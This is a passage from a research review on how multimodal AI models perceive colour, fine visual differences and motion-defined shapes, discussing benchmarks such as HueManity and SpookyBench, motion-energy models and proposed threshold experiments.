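The language component also affects which differences a model can detect. The 3-, 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL have encoders of the same size, and all three detected blur at about the same level (2.4 to 2.9). But the level at which they detected a covered patch was 47.5 for the 3-billion version, 42.7 for the 7-billion and 11.7 for the 72-billion. The larger models evidently made better use of the encoder's output.

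A larger language part does not help with everything, though. In *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs*, Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick the matching face from four pictures, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. With unaltered faces, the three versions of Qwen2.5-VL were right 34%, 78% and 51% of the time, in order of size. When the matching face had been restyled, they scored 23%, 10% and 32%.

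### Colours that look the same

The colours in two pairs can differ by the same amount in pixel values, even though people easily distinguish one pair and not the other. Colour scientists therefore use formulas such as ΔE00, designed so that colours separated by equal distances look about equally different to people. A model receives pixel values and isn't limited by the human eye, so its errors could follow either measure.

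*Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception* tested Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B in over 68,000 trials. The models had to find the odd colour out, say whether two colours were the same, or match one colour to another. In every task, ΔE00, a formula for the colour differences people perceive, predicted the models' successes and failures better than distances between pixel values did. When lightness stayed constant, no other property of the colours improved the prediction. When lightness varied too, the models departed systematically from the formula.

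The human-like pattern develops inside the network. In Qwen3-VL, distances between the vectors for the image patches followed pixel values almost perfectly at the input (R² = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit) and ΔE00 much less well (0.46). *Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception* concludes that the models acquired human colour space from the people who produced their training data. This is plausible, since people name colours and choose which photographs to publish, but image formats and cameras are also designed around human eyes, and the experiments do not separate these influences. A good fit to ΔE00 also shows only that the models tend to find the same colour pairs hardest as people do. They could still need differences several times larger to tell the colours apart.

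Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, reached a more negative conclusion about 50 encoders. For each of 18 reference colours, they sampled 250 colours that people would confuse with it and 250 that people would not. They then compared the 250 of these 500 colours that the encoder placed closest to the reference with the 250 that people would confuse with it, dividing the number of colours in both sets by the number in either set. The best encoder scored about 0.22, which they describe as weak agreement.

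Even the best encoder's score of 0.22 is worse than chance. A random choice of 250 colours would share about 125 with the human group, giving a score of 125/375, or 0.33, while a score of 0.22 means that only about 90 were shared. Because the confusable colours surround the reference, an encoder would have to place distant colours closer to the reference than near ones to score below chance. It seems more likely that the calculation differed from its description. Until that is cleared up, the study is weak evidence against the finding based on models' answers. Both results could also be right, if human-like colour distances emerge only in the later layers of a multimodal model.

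### Which picture looks better?

Most pictures that people compare in daily life differ by far more than a threshold. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (Mehmood, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge such differences as people do. The study used ten scenes, each processed by seven methods for fitting a wide range of brightness onto an ordinary screen. Twenty people in a dark room compared the versions in pairs, choosing which had more contrast, which was more colourful and which they preferred. Six models compared each pair three times. Mehmood and colleagues used the choices to rank the seven methods, then correlated each model's ranking with the human one.

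| Model | Contrast | Colourfulness | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.54–0.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.54–0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.54–0.64 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.54–0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.54–0.64 |

No model agreed closely with people on all three. But the correlations are based on only seven methods. A correlation of 0.93 means that two pairs of neighbours in the ranking swapped places, and the correlations of 0.75 or below are not statistically significant. The data support the claim that Qwen and Claude rank colourfulness much as people do, but they cannot show whether GPT-5.2 is better than Claude at judging contrast.

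Repeating the question would not have revealed the errors. Claude changed its answer about contrast in only 1.9% of cases, fewer than any other model, yet its ranking agreed only moderately with the human ranking. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* found the same pattern in July 2026 with symbols from eye charts: every model passed a check of internal consistency, but accuracy ranged from 43% to 97%. An overseer who gets the same answer three times therefore learns that the model is stable, but little about whether it is right.

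### Lines, overlapping shapes and hidden letters

A patient can lose one visual ability and keep others, so neurologists use batteries of short tests to find out which are impaired. In late 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took 51 tests of this kind, 29 from clinical batteries and 22 from experimental psychology. The low-level tests required simple comparisons of length, size or orientation. The mid-level tests required grouping fragments or separating overlapping figures, and the high-level tests required naming objects. The norms for healthy adults came from published data and an online experiment with 60 people.

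The models were slightly better than people at high-level recognition and clearly worse at the other two levels. Clinicians regard a score more than two standard deviations below the healthy average as a significant deficit. On the 50 tests with suitable norms, GPT-4o and Claude each had 18 such deficits and Gemini had 16, whereas a healthy adult would be expected to have about one. The three models also had largely the same strengths and weaknesses.

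Some of the tests behind these counts had only five questions, so a single mistake lowers the score by 20 percentage points. That can be enough to count as a "deficit" on tests where nearly all healthy adults score 100%. The high-level tests also mostly asked for names, while many of the others asked for comparisons, so the models may have had trouble with comparing rather than with low-level vision. But trouble with comparing can't explain their errors in naming overlapping figures. The models named letters and shapes as well as people did when the figures stood apart, but did considerably worse when the same figures overlapped. The task was also the same, so the overlap must have caused the errors.

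In *HueManity*, Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2025) made the grouping problem harder. Their images resemble the plates opticians use to test for colour blindness, and each shows two characters made of dots of one colour among dots of another. They chose 25 colour pairs that people could distinguish, so the test measures whether an observer can group dots into a shape. As a control, they showed the models the same characters in plain white on black.

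| Observer | Two digits, dots | Two digits, plain | Letters and digits, dots | Letters and digits, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (16) | 99.4% | – | 93.3% | – |
| ResNet-50, trained on 2,000 images | 96.5% | – | 94.5% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.6% | 100% | 3.0% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 19.0% | 100% | 0.6% | 72.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.4% | 100% | 0% | 82.2% |

The control shows that the models can read, and the images contain enough information for an ordinary convolutional network to solve the task after modest training. When Grover and colleagues shrank the images from 900 to 300 pixels a side, GPT-4.1's accuracy on digits rose from 34% to 49%, and GPT-4.1 mini's rose from 18% to 39%. They compare this to squinting, which blurs the dots together and leaves the outline of the character. With only 100 images per size, the increase for GPT-4.1 is uncertain, but the one for GPT-4.1 mini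 is too large to be due to chance. The improvement also fits most models' low sensitivity to coarse patterns. An overseer who suspects that a model has missed a large, faint shape can try showing it a smaller copy of the image.

Grover and colleagues suspect that the weakness lies in the models' architecture, because training did not fix it. After they fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 500 dot images, it still read none of them correctly, and its accuracy on plain characters fell from 80% to 0%. But the loss of an ability the model already had probably points to a bad training run. Gemma was also trained on each of its 500 images only three times, while ResNet-50 was trained on each of its 2,000 images 30 times, which is 40 times as many presentations in total. The experiment leaves open whether a multimodal model could learn the task with proper training.

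### Which weaknesses remain in late 2026?

The models in the dot-pattern experiment date from spring 2025, and those in the clinical tests and the study of noticeable differences are mostly older, so their scores may not reflect current models. Later models still had basic perceptual weaknesses, though. *KidVis* (2026) tested 20 models on ten kinds of simple visual task that children of six or seven can do, such as tracking, discrimination and completing partial figures. The children averaged 95.3, while GPT-5 scored 67.3. Larger models did not reliably score higher than smaller ones.

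*HumanSightBench*, from November 2026, shows how fast some of these abilities are changing. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.4% on questions about colour, compared with 37.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 83.4% on fine-grained discrimination and 82.5% on structured material such as charts. Its weakest category was grounding (counting and finding things that fit an abstract description), where it scored 31.7%, up from 11.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

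These percentages exaggerate how often a current model fails on ordinary pictures, because the benchmark's developers included only questions that three people had all answered correctly, and then removed the ones that were easy for models. But the scoring understates how often an overseer would see a failure, because it counted a question as solved if any one of three attempts was right, and an overseer usually sees only one.

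The best models thus no longer do worst on small visible differences, at least when the difference is large enough for three people to agree on. It is not known whether they have also caught up at the limits of visibility, because no published study has tested GPT-6 Astra or its competitors on contrast thresholds, faint watermarks or hidden dot patterns. The files and code for *HueManity* are public, so anyone with access to a current model could rerun at least that test.

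## Can models see shapes that only motion reveals?

The hidden characters in *HueManity* were hard to read, but in every image their dots had a different colour from the others. An experimenter can also remove every difference except movement. Suppose a screen is full of black and white speckles that drift upwards inside the outline of a duck and downwards everywhere else. A person soon sees the duck, but it disappears if the video pauses, because any single frame is random noise.

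Vision scientists use these motion-defined shapes because ordinary video contains many other clues. A single frame of a child in mid-air above a trampoline is enough to answer "jumping", so a correct answer does not show that the observer used motion. When each frame on its own is noise, an observer can do better than chance only by comparing frames.

### Random dots and coherence

The standard display is the random-dot kinematogram, a cloud of dots in which some move in the same direction and the rest move at random. Coherence is the percentage of dots that move together, and it controls how hard the direction is to see, as contrast does for stripes. At 0% there is no overall direction. People judge the direction more accurately and quickly as coherence rises, which is why *Neural Dynamics Model of Visual Decision-Making* (2024) treats it as the display's most important setting.

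Research on decision-making in primates often uses coherences of 0, 3.2, 6.4, 12.8, 25.6, 51.2 and 100%, as *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* does. Researchers can also use adaptive methods to choose the levels. In *A computational framework for integrating Predictive processes with evidence Accumulation Models (PAM)* (2024), participants first did 200 trials of a Bayesian procedure that estimated the coherence at which each of them would be right 90% of the time.

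Some laboratories let the remaining dots move in other directions, and others replace them at random positions. The choice matters a lot for a model that receives only some of the frames. If a program makes a new random choice of which dots to replace at each step, and the coherence is p, only a fraction pᵏ of the dots move together for all k steps. A model that receives every third frame at 51.2% coherence therefore gets an effective coherence of 0.512³, or 13%. At 25.6%, it gets less than 2%. Many experiments also interleave three sets of dots, so that a dot from the first frame next appears in the fourth. The first, third and fifth frames would then have no dots in common.

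### SpookyBench

Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues built SpookyBench, a set of motion-defined words, objects and scenes for testing video models, and described it in *Time Blindness* (2025). Each video of a word or object starts from a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to it. A program creates two fields of random black and white speckles, each 1 to 3 pixels wide. Pixels inside the mask show one field as it slides in one direction, and pixels outside show the other as it slides in the opposite direction:

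F_t(x, y) = N_fg(x, y + vt) inside the mask

F_t(x, y) = N_bg(x, y − vt) outside the mask

Here F_t is the picture at frame t, v is the speed in pixels per frame, and N_fg and N_bg are the two fields, which wrap around at the edges. The mask stays still. For scenes, the researchers estimated the depth of each point in a real video, then let speckles move only within a chosen range of depths.

The set has 451 videos: 210 of words or phrases, 184 of objects (including 28 simple geometric shapes) and 57 of scenes. They last seven seconds on average. Six people watched every video and typed what they saw. Their answers were correct about 98% of the time overall, and 94% of the time for scenes, the hardest category.

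The project page of *Time Blindness* (2026) lists 29 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all scored 0%. Step-by-step instructions to look for regions that move differently did not help, and neither did lenient marking by GPT-4o, which accepted synonyms and partial matches. According to the supplement, the answers were unrelated to the videos. One response was a list of times in seconds, another repeated part of the question, and the Qwen models kept answering "clock" or "coffee cup".

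The researchers also checked whether models fail because they receive too few frames. Three people watched 120 of the videos at different frame rates. They named over 95% at 20 or 30 frames per second, 59% at 10 and none at 1. Four models, GPT-4o and three Qwen models, scored 0% at every rate. In an earlier run with 60 videos, lowering the frame rate affected words most. At 10 frames per second, people read 36% of the words but named 80% of the object images. Letters have thin strokes, so at a low frame rate the speckles probably move out of a stroke before the next frame.

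### What a score of zero can show

An overseer should not ask any of these 29 models to read motion-defined text, but 0% on a naming task is a poor measure of sensitivity. To name a duck, an observer has to detect motion, separate the two regions, recover the outline and recognise it. A model that managed only the first step would score the same as one that received blank frames. In a two-choice test, that slight ability might raise the score from 50%, which is chance, to 60%. The benchmark also cannot give a coherence threshold for words and objects, because all the speckles within a region move together and so only the highest coherence is tested.

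The models' zeros on the 28 simple shapes are a little suspicious, because a model that answered "circle" every time would presumably have got at least one right. In the earlier run, people who watched at 1 frame per second got 9% of the shapes, though they identified nothing in the other categories. Perhaps the models fell back on stock answers like "clock", or the marking was too strict for shapes.

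Part of the signal may be lost before it reaches the encoder. Gemini samples one frame per second by default, a rate at which people also score zero, and the frame-rate test included no Gemini model. Too few frames cannot fully explain the results of the four models it did include, but resizing could still contribute. Commercial services may also recompress uploaded videos, and random speckles are about the hardest thing to compress.

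Resizing could explain why two vision networks, V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3, did so poorly at detecting hidden shapes in an experiment reported in the supplement. The researchers trained them to classify videos as containing a hidden shape or only noise. This two-way task could have revealed slight sensitivity, but both networks stayed close to 50% accuracy. The training clips measured 256 by 256 pixels, while the originals measure 960 by 540, so each new pixel covers about eight old ones. If the software averages the eight, the contrast of single-pixel speckles falls to about 35% of the original (1/√8). If it keeps one pixel and drops the other seven, many speckles will vanish between frames instead of moving, which leaves little motion to detect. Three-pixel speckles would survive resizing better.

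After 80 passes through 100 training videos, the two networks' accuracy on those same videos was still below 53%, where guessing would give about 50%. Networks of this size can usually memorise a hundred videos even with arbitrary labels, so something was probably wrong with the training. A third model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 0% on the same two-way question. Its answers were most likely unusable, because giving valid answers that were always wrong would require telling the two kinds of video apart perfectly and reversing the labels.

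Fine-tuning on the naming task failed too. In the first version of the paper, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 400 videos. They later trained InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B on up to 1,100 videos, with 30 passes through the set, and accuracy on the test videos remained at 0%. They conclude that the architecture of these models cannot process purely temporal information. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 1,100 videos. *Which Way Did It Move?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 100,000 videos to teach LLaVA-Video-7B a much easier task, naming the direction in which a single visible object moved. The model's accuracy rose from 27.6%, near the 25% expected from guessing, to 99.7%. No published work appears to have trained a multimodal model on motion-defined shapes at that scale.

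In its most informative test, *Time Blindness* used a classical optical-flow algorithm to estimate how each part of the picture was moving, then drew the boundaries between differently moving regions onto the noisy frames. Qwen2-VL-7B then scored 51.5% and GPT-4o 59.1%, though accuracy on scenes was still 3.5% at best. So the video files do contain the shapes, and the models can often name them once they are outlined, but the models don't get from motion to outline on their own. The test doesn't show why. The algorithm presumably worked on full-size frames, so its outlines would help a model that loses the speckles in resizing just as much as one that cannot compare frames.

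### A detection rate that does not fit

*Time Blindness* also reports that word detection jumps from about 0% to 85.7% once the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds 2.5 decibels. The observers in that test must have been models, because the accompanying figure compares direct with step-by-step prompts, and a slide by Upadhyay and colleagues is headed "Model performance vs SNR". Yet every model scored 0% on the benchmark's 210 videos of words.

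The jump at 2.5 decibels cannot have come from the word videos, whichever of the paper's measures that figure refers to. The basic ratio compares the energy at motion boundaries with the variance of a still frame. The word videos average −39 decibels on this ratio, so all of them would lie far below the jump. On another measure, the consistency of motion over time, they average 7.8 with a standard deviation of 0.65. Practically all of them would then lie above the jump, and the models should have read most of the words.

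The most likely explanation is a separate set of videos with a stronger signal, perhaps strong enough for the words to show in single frames. The supplement does not describe such a set. A score of 85.7% also matches 6 correct answers out of 7, so the sample may have been tiny. The project page describes detection as a step function, with similar steps at 6 decibels for images and 9 for scenes. A few videos can easily produce a step by chance, so these values should not serve as thresholds until the stimuli and sample sizes are public.

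### Newer models

The newest commercial model on the SpookyBench list is Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested later models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They were designing a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that lets websites tell people from programs. Each of their 600 three-second videos shows a four-character string, a rotating object or a human action, made of dots against a background of other moving dots. The observer picks one of six answers, so random guessing is right 16.7% of the time.

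In the main test, models operated a web browser as agents. The ten models in the standard browser framework scored between 13.8% and 16.8%, and GPT-5.4 reached 20.8% with its own computer-use tool. This is a realistic test of the CAPTCHA but a poor measure of perception. The agents viewed the page through screenshots, so they may never have received two frames close enough together to compare. Seven of the ten models also got exactly 13.5% of the strings right, or 27 out of 200. Independent guessing would very rarely produce such close agreement, so these agents probably picked the same option every time, such as the first, and that option happened to be right 27 times.

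A supplementary test is more useful, because it sent the models ten frames per second directly.

| Percentage correct | Strings | Objects | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, full video | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Ten models, full video | 12.0–21.5 | 13.0–24.5 | 16.7–23.0 |
| Ten models, background dots removed | 94.5–100 | 59.6–78.5 | 21.5–33.2 |

With the background present, the ten models averaged between 17.0% and 20.9%, all slightly above the 16.7% expected from guessing. For an unbiased observer with six options, 20.9% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2, which is very low but may not be zero. With 600 videos, the margin of error is about 3 points, so luck would not usually produce a lead over guessing as large as the best model's. But a lucky score is more likely when picking the best of ten models, and a preference for certain options could account for a point or two.

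Removing the background dots leaves dots only where the string or object is, so it is visible in a single frame. The models' high scores on strings in this condition show that they understood the question and could read, but not that they can see motion.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because people saw the videos at 30 frames per second and the models received 10. In SpookyBench, people's accuracy fell by roughly two fifths at 10 frames per second. People might do better at that rate on these videos, which have different speeds and speckles, but Zhang and colleagues did not report a human score for it. Even so, frame rate is unlikely to be the only problem, because ten models had d′ values near zero.

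### Figures made of moving lights

The actions in that study are shown as point-light displays, in which a few dots mark the joints of a moving person. People readily recognise walking, dancing or boxing from them. Motion is not the only cue in these displays, however. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) notes that people can detect an upright figure in a single frame if its limbs are extended. A version of Gemini 2.0 mistook one such frame for a constellation. Other versions did better, but rotating the image by 20 degrees disrupted every model in the comparison.

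*Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 158 clips of one person and 70 of two people interacting. The models chose one of three labels for each clip. On the clips of one person, their accuracy ranged from 29% to 46%, depending on the model and the kind of label, compared with 33% for guessing. Two human observers averaged about 93%.

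The models received only eight consecutive frames, each 128 pixels square, and Gemini received them as tiles of a single picture. If the clips ran at 30 frames per second, eight frames last about a quarter of a second, a fraction of one stride. The human observers presumably watched for longer. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether models can recognise actions from moving lights.

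Zhang and colleagues' condition without background dots is a fairer test because it gave the models about 30 frames spread over three seconds. The best model correctly identified 33% of the actions, twice the rate expected from guessing, while people identified all of them. Camouflage cannot explain this gap, since nothing hid the figure. The models apparently get some information from the dots, but not enough to tell most actions apart.

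### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published coherence threshold for any multimodal model. Two simple tasks would provide one. In the first, the observer says whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. In the second, a rectangle of dots drifts one way and the surrounding dots drift the other, and the observer says whether the rectangle is upright or on its side. Guessing gives 50% correct in both. The first task requires only the overall direction. The second requires the observer to separate two regions, as SpookyBench does, but not to name anything unusual. People can do the second kind of task. Participants in *Object segmentation from common fate* (2024) managed a harder version, in which they saw the candidate shapes only after the video ended.

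The experimenter should draw only the frames that the model will receive, perhaps 16, with dots several pixels wide that move a few pixels from one frame to the next. The video should use a frame rate that the service will keep, and it needs the same precautions against resizing and compression as still images. Replacing dots once per frame, without interleaving, ensures that the model receives the stated coherence.

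People should then watch the same 16 frames at the same rate. A second group could watch a smooth version at 30 frames per second or more, which would show how much of any difference between people and models comes from the frame rate. If people also fail with the model's frames, the model's failure is due to its settings and isn't evidence that it sees motion less well than people do.

Showing 200 new dot patterns at each of the seven standard coherence levels, for both tasks, takes 2,800 videos. That is about 12 million tokens at Gemini's higher resolution setting, which is affordable for most models. The top level should have more trials, to tell slight sensitivity from none. With 1,000 videos at 100% coherence, a model that is right 55% of the time would have a confidence interval of about 52% to 58%. If accuracy rises with coherence and passes 75%, fitting a Weibull curve with a guess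 rate of 50% gives the threshold.

Several controls would help to interpret a failure or a surprising success in the left–right task:

| Display | Observer that uses motion | Observer that guesses from single frames |
|---|---|---|
| Dots at 100% coherence | Nearly always right | About 50% |
| The same frames in reverse order | Reverses its answers | Tends to repeat its answers |
| One frame repeated 16 times | About 50% | About 50% |
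| One large visible disc that moves | Nearly always right | About 50% |

The repeated frame matters because a stimulus can contain static clues that the experimenter hasn't noticed. In SpookyBench, the 3-pixel speckles sit on a grid, and the grids inside and outside the mask can become misaligned, so a program that detects the misalignment might find the outline in a single frame. An experimenter can avoid this by placing dots at random positions.

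The visible-disc test distinguishes a failure to perceive motion from a failure to name its direction. Lee and colleagues found that most video models were close to chance when asked which way a single plain object moved. Yet a simple classifier could identify the direction from the output of LLaVA-Video-7B's vision encoder 99.8% of the time. The classifier may have relied on the object's position in successive frames, so the encoder may not respond to motion itself. Still, the result shows that a model can fail a left–right question even when its encoder's output contains enough information to answer it. A model that fails with the disc should be judged on the rectangle task, which doesn't require it to name a direction.

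With an open-weight model, the experimenter can run the same classifier test on the dot videos. The dots fill the screen in every frame, so their position doesn't help the classifier. If the classifier stays at 50% when all the dots move together, even after training on many thousands of videos, the motion signal was probably lost in the encoder or before it.

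## What computation recovers shape from motion, and which models have it?

An encoder that loses the motion signal in a cloud of dots probably lacks a computation that human vision has. The standard model of that computation is motion energy, the output of filters tuned to movement in one direction.

### Motion as a slanted streak

Imagine a row of four pixels, where 1 is light, −1 is dark and 0 is mid-grey. A striped pattern moves along the row to the right, by one pixel per frame. With the frames written one below the other, it looks like this:

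| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Frame 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Frame 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Frame 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The light pixels form a streak that slants down to the right. A pattern moving left would slant down to the left, and a still one would form vertical columns. Detecting the direction of movement therefore means detecting the direction of the slant.

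A filter does this by multiplying the brightness of each cell in the table by a weight, then adding the results to get its response. If the weights match the numbers in the table, the response is 8. The response drops to 0 if the pattern starts one pixel further right, and becomes −8 if light and dark swap places. A change in a single filter's response could therefore come from a change in direction, position or brightness.

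The remedy is a second filter with the same slant, shifted by one pixel (a quarter of the pattern's cycle). It gives 0 for the original pattern and 8 for the shifted one. The motion energy is the sum of the two squared responses:

E = 8² + 0² = 64

The energy from the pair of filters tuned to rightward movement stays at 64 wherever the pattern starts and whichever stripes are light. The mirror-image pair, tuned to leftward movement, gives an energy of 0 for the same frames.

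Random speckles are a mixture of stripes of many widths, so a full model needs pairs of filters for many widths, speeds and directions. To find a shape, it compares the pairs' energies across the image. For the duck made of drifting speckles, upward energy is higher inside the outline and downward energy is higher outside, so the outline lies where the balance changes. This is one way to compute common fate, the grouping of elements that move together, without recognising anything in any single frame.

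### Forty networks and a model from neuroscience

In *Object segmentation from common fate*, Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge (2024) tested a motion-energy model that Simoncelli and Heeger published in 1998 and fitted to recordings from MT, a brain area that processes motion. A small filter can't detect whether a moving edge is also sliding along its own length, so the model has a second stage that combines many filters to find the one movement that fits them all.

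The researchers compared this motion estimator with 40 trained optical-flow networks, which compute features for two frames separately and then match them to estimate movement. Each estimator's output went to the same type of small segmentation network, which learned to mark the moving object in 901 realistic rendered videos. The researchers then replaced the contents of 100 test videos with 500 dots that followed the original motion. Each dot lasted eight frames, and none of the segmentation networks had trained on dots.

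The score is the area shared by the predicted and true shapes, divided by the area covered by either, so 1 is perfect.

| Motion estimator | Original videos | Random dots |
|---|---|---|
| Motion energy | 0.759 | 0.600 |
| GMFlow (best network on dots) | 0.885 | 0.381 |
| FlowNet2 SD | 0.828 | 0.377 |
| RAFT (best version on dots) | 0.886 | 0.132 |
| FlowFormer++ (best on original videos) | 0.908 | 0.092 |

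The networks that did best on ordinary video were among the worst on dots, probably because their features depend on textures that dots don't have. The motion-energy model uses nine frames and the networks use only two, but giving networks nine frames widened the gap. A larger segmentation system built on RAFT did no better, scoring 0.838 on the original videos and 0.026 on dots, so the weakness must be in how the networks estimate motion.

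In a related laboratory task, twelve people watched a shape made of dots cross the screen for one second, then chose between two candidate shapes. Each person did this 500 times. The models chose the candidate that overlapped more with their predicted shape. People beat every optical-flow network, while the motion-energy model did as well as the best participants. This is good evidence that motion energy is sufficient for the task. It is weaker evidence that the model and people segment equally well, because people had to remember the shape and sometimes pressed the wrong key, whereas the model could compare the shapes pixel by pixel.

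Tangemann and colleagues also trained the motion-energy model on the rendered videos instead of keeping its original weights. When they adjusted the first stage's filters and trained the second stage from scratch, the score on ordinary video rose from 0.759 to 0.827, but the score on dots fell from 0.600 to 0.395. When they trained every layer from scratch, the dot score was only 0.027. So an architecture that can compute motion energy may not learn to do so, because training on ordinary video favors solutions that also use appearance.

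### Actions without appearance

Nobody seems to have repeated the segmentation experiment independently, but Kumar and Giese (2026), in *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, used the same motion-energy model for a different task. They taught 22 people to label five exercises, such as lunges and push-ups, from four ordinary videos of each. The participants then classified 75 ordinary clips, followed by two versions of the same clips with the appearance removed. In one version, a noise pattern moved with the motion in the original clip. The other used 500 dots that each lasted eight frames, which made the background flicker and the body stand out less. Chance accuracy was 20%.

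| Percentage correct | Ordinary video | Moving noise | Moving dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| Two-pathway model | 94.8 | 68.4 | 64.3 |
| Without its coherence gate | 96.4 | 60.7 | 33.5 |
| With motion energy instead of optical flow and gate | 94.6 | 66.8 | 24.5 |
| With pixels only | 95.5 | 24.9 | 19.7 |
| MViTv2, a standard video network | 100 | 26.8 | 20.9 |

The two-pathway model processes pixels in one pathway and optical flow in the other. A classical algorithm computes the flow, so motion energy is not the only computation that works. The coherence gate then applies common fate. At each point, it averages the directions of movement across a 9-by-9-pixel window, treating each direction as an arrow of length 1. The average arrow has a length of 1 if all the directions agree and a length close to 0 if they are random. The gate suppresses movement where this length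 is below 0.3, which removes much of the flicker.

Motion energy worked on noise but was barely better than guessing on dots, even though the dots matched those in the segmentation study in number and lifetime. The missing gate is a likely reason, since the optical-flow version also did badly on dots when it lacked the gate. In the segmentation study, a trained network compared neighbouring movements after the motion-energy stage. Detecting local movement is apparently not enough without a later stage that determines which movements belong together.

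The gap between people and the two-pathway model is less certain because they were tested differently. People had already seen the ordinary versions of the same clips, and each clip looped until they answered, for up to 30 seconds. They also saw 75 clips that the researchers had chosen to avoid very easy and very hard ones, while the models classified a set of 174.

Monkeys' brains show a similar ability to generalise. In *Better, But Not Sufficient*, Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026) recorded from 131 sites in two macaques' inferotemporal cortex, an area best known for recognising objects by their shape, during 300-millisecond videos. They trained a decoder to read the direction of an object's movement from brain activity recorded during ordinary videos, then tested it on versions made of moving noise. The decoder still worked, but when they did the same with the internal activity of video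 networks, accuracy fell to chance.

This shows that the cortex represents direction in much the same way whether or not the object is visible in a single frame, and that the networks do not. The networks may still contain some information about the direction of the noise in a different format, which a decoder trained on the noise videos might have found.

### Supplying the motion separately

Some researchers give a network the motion directly as point tracks, which record where selected points in a scene move from frame to frame. Davison, Hao and Sevilla-Lara (2026) found in *It's a Matter of Time* that tracks alone carry information about actions, the stiffness of fabrics and the species of a bird. Their track-based model recognised owls and woodpeckers, which a similar model trained on pixels missed completely.

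In *The Time Machine*, Skackauskas, Hao and Sevilla-Lara (2026) trained a network called TIME entirely on tracks from 140 hours of simulated collisions between simple objects. TIME receives a quarter of the tracks in a scene and learns to fill in the rest. On 14 pairs of opposite actions in real video, such as moving something up or down, a simple classifier reached 88.5% accuracy using TIME's output and 89.4% using that of V-JEPA 2, a video encoder trained on over 12,000 times as many hours. Adding TIME's output to V-JEPA 2's raised accuracy on detailed human activities by almost 11 points, to 45.6%, but made almost no difference on two other datasets.

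These results show how much a network can learn from motion that has already been measured. For real videos, both studies got their tracks from CoTracker3, a separate network that works on pixels. Neither study tested motion-defined shapes. If the tracker loses the speckles, a network that receives only its tracks cannot recover them.

Li, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *GenMatter*, concentrated on the grouping step. GenMatter, their model, starts from points with known positions and velocities. It collects nearby points into particles, and particles into clusters that move roughly as rigid objects. The velocity it expects of a particle is

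v = t + (R − I)(p − q)

where t is the cluster's shift between frames, R its rotation, I the identity matrix (no rotation), p the particle's position and q the cluster's centre. The program repeatedly reassigns particles to the clusters whose position and movement fit them best. A spinning object can therefore stay in one cluster even though its opposite edges move in opposite directions, which a simple comparison of directions would split.

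In a test with 27 dot displays, 150 people judged whether two coloured dots belonged to the same object. GenMatter's accuracy on each display closely followed theirs (r² = 0.86), and it made some of the same mistakes. In one display with slow sliding movement, 84% of people and 88% of GenMatter's runs wrongly put the two dots on the same object. Without clusters, r² fell to 0.41 or less. For FlowSAM, a trained video-segmentation network, r² was 0.04.

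GenMatter also labelled 94% of pixels correctly in videos of rotating objects with camouflaged textures, compared with 87% for FlowSAM. For these videos it used optical flow from RAFT, which had failed on random dots in the segmentation study, so camouflaged textures are probably an easier test of motion detection. GenMatter is a good model of how people group movements, but it does not explain how people detect them, because other software supplied the velocities in both experiments.

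### Where a failing model loses the motion

A multimodal model may fail to report motion because the signal never reaches it, because no part of it computes motion from the signal, or because it computes the motion but does not use the result in its answer.

When software skips frames, it is hard to rule out that motion information was lost before it reached the model. In Kumar and Giese's experiment, the pixels-only model received every fifth frame, while the optical flow was computed from consecutive frames. If the dots expired at staggered times, only three in eight would have lasted from one frame the model received to the next. This loss, rather than the model's architecture, may explain part of its failure on dots. The optical-flow networks in the segmentation study received neighbouring frames, so their failure is much better evidence that they lack a suitable computation.

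Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, distinguished between a computation that a model lacks and one that it has but doesn't use. They built multimodal models with two encoders: SigLIP, which processes each frame on its own, and V-JEPA 2.1, which processes frames together. They asked 540 three-choice questions about relative speed, and trained simple classifiers to read the correct answer at each stage of the model.

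| Percentage correct (guessing: 33.3) | SigLIP | V-JEPA 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the encoder's output | 36 | 87 |
| The model's own answers, after ordinary training | near chance | 34 |
| The model's own answers, after extra training on altered clips | 35 | 93 |

With V-JEPA, the information was already present, but the model had not learned to use it because captions and ordinary questions rarely depend on speed. The extra training used clips that the researchers had reversed, mirrored or sped up, so that the same scene appeared with different correct answers and only the change determined which answer was correct.

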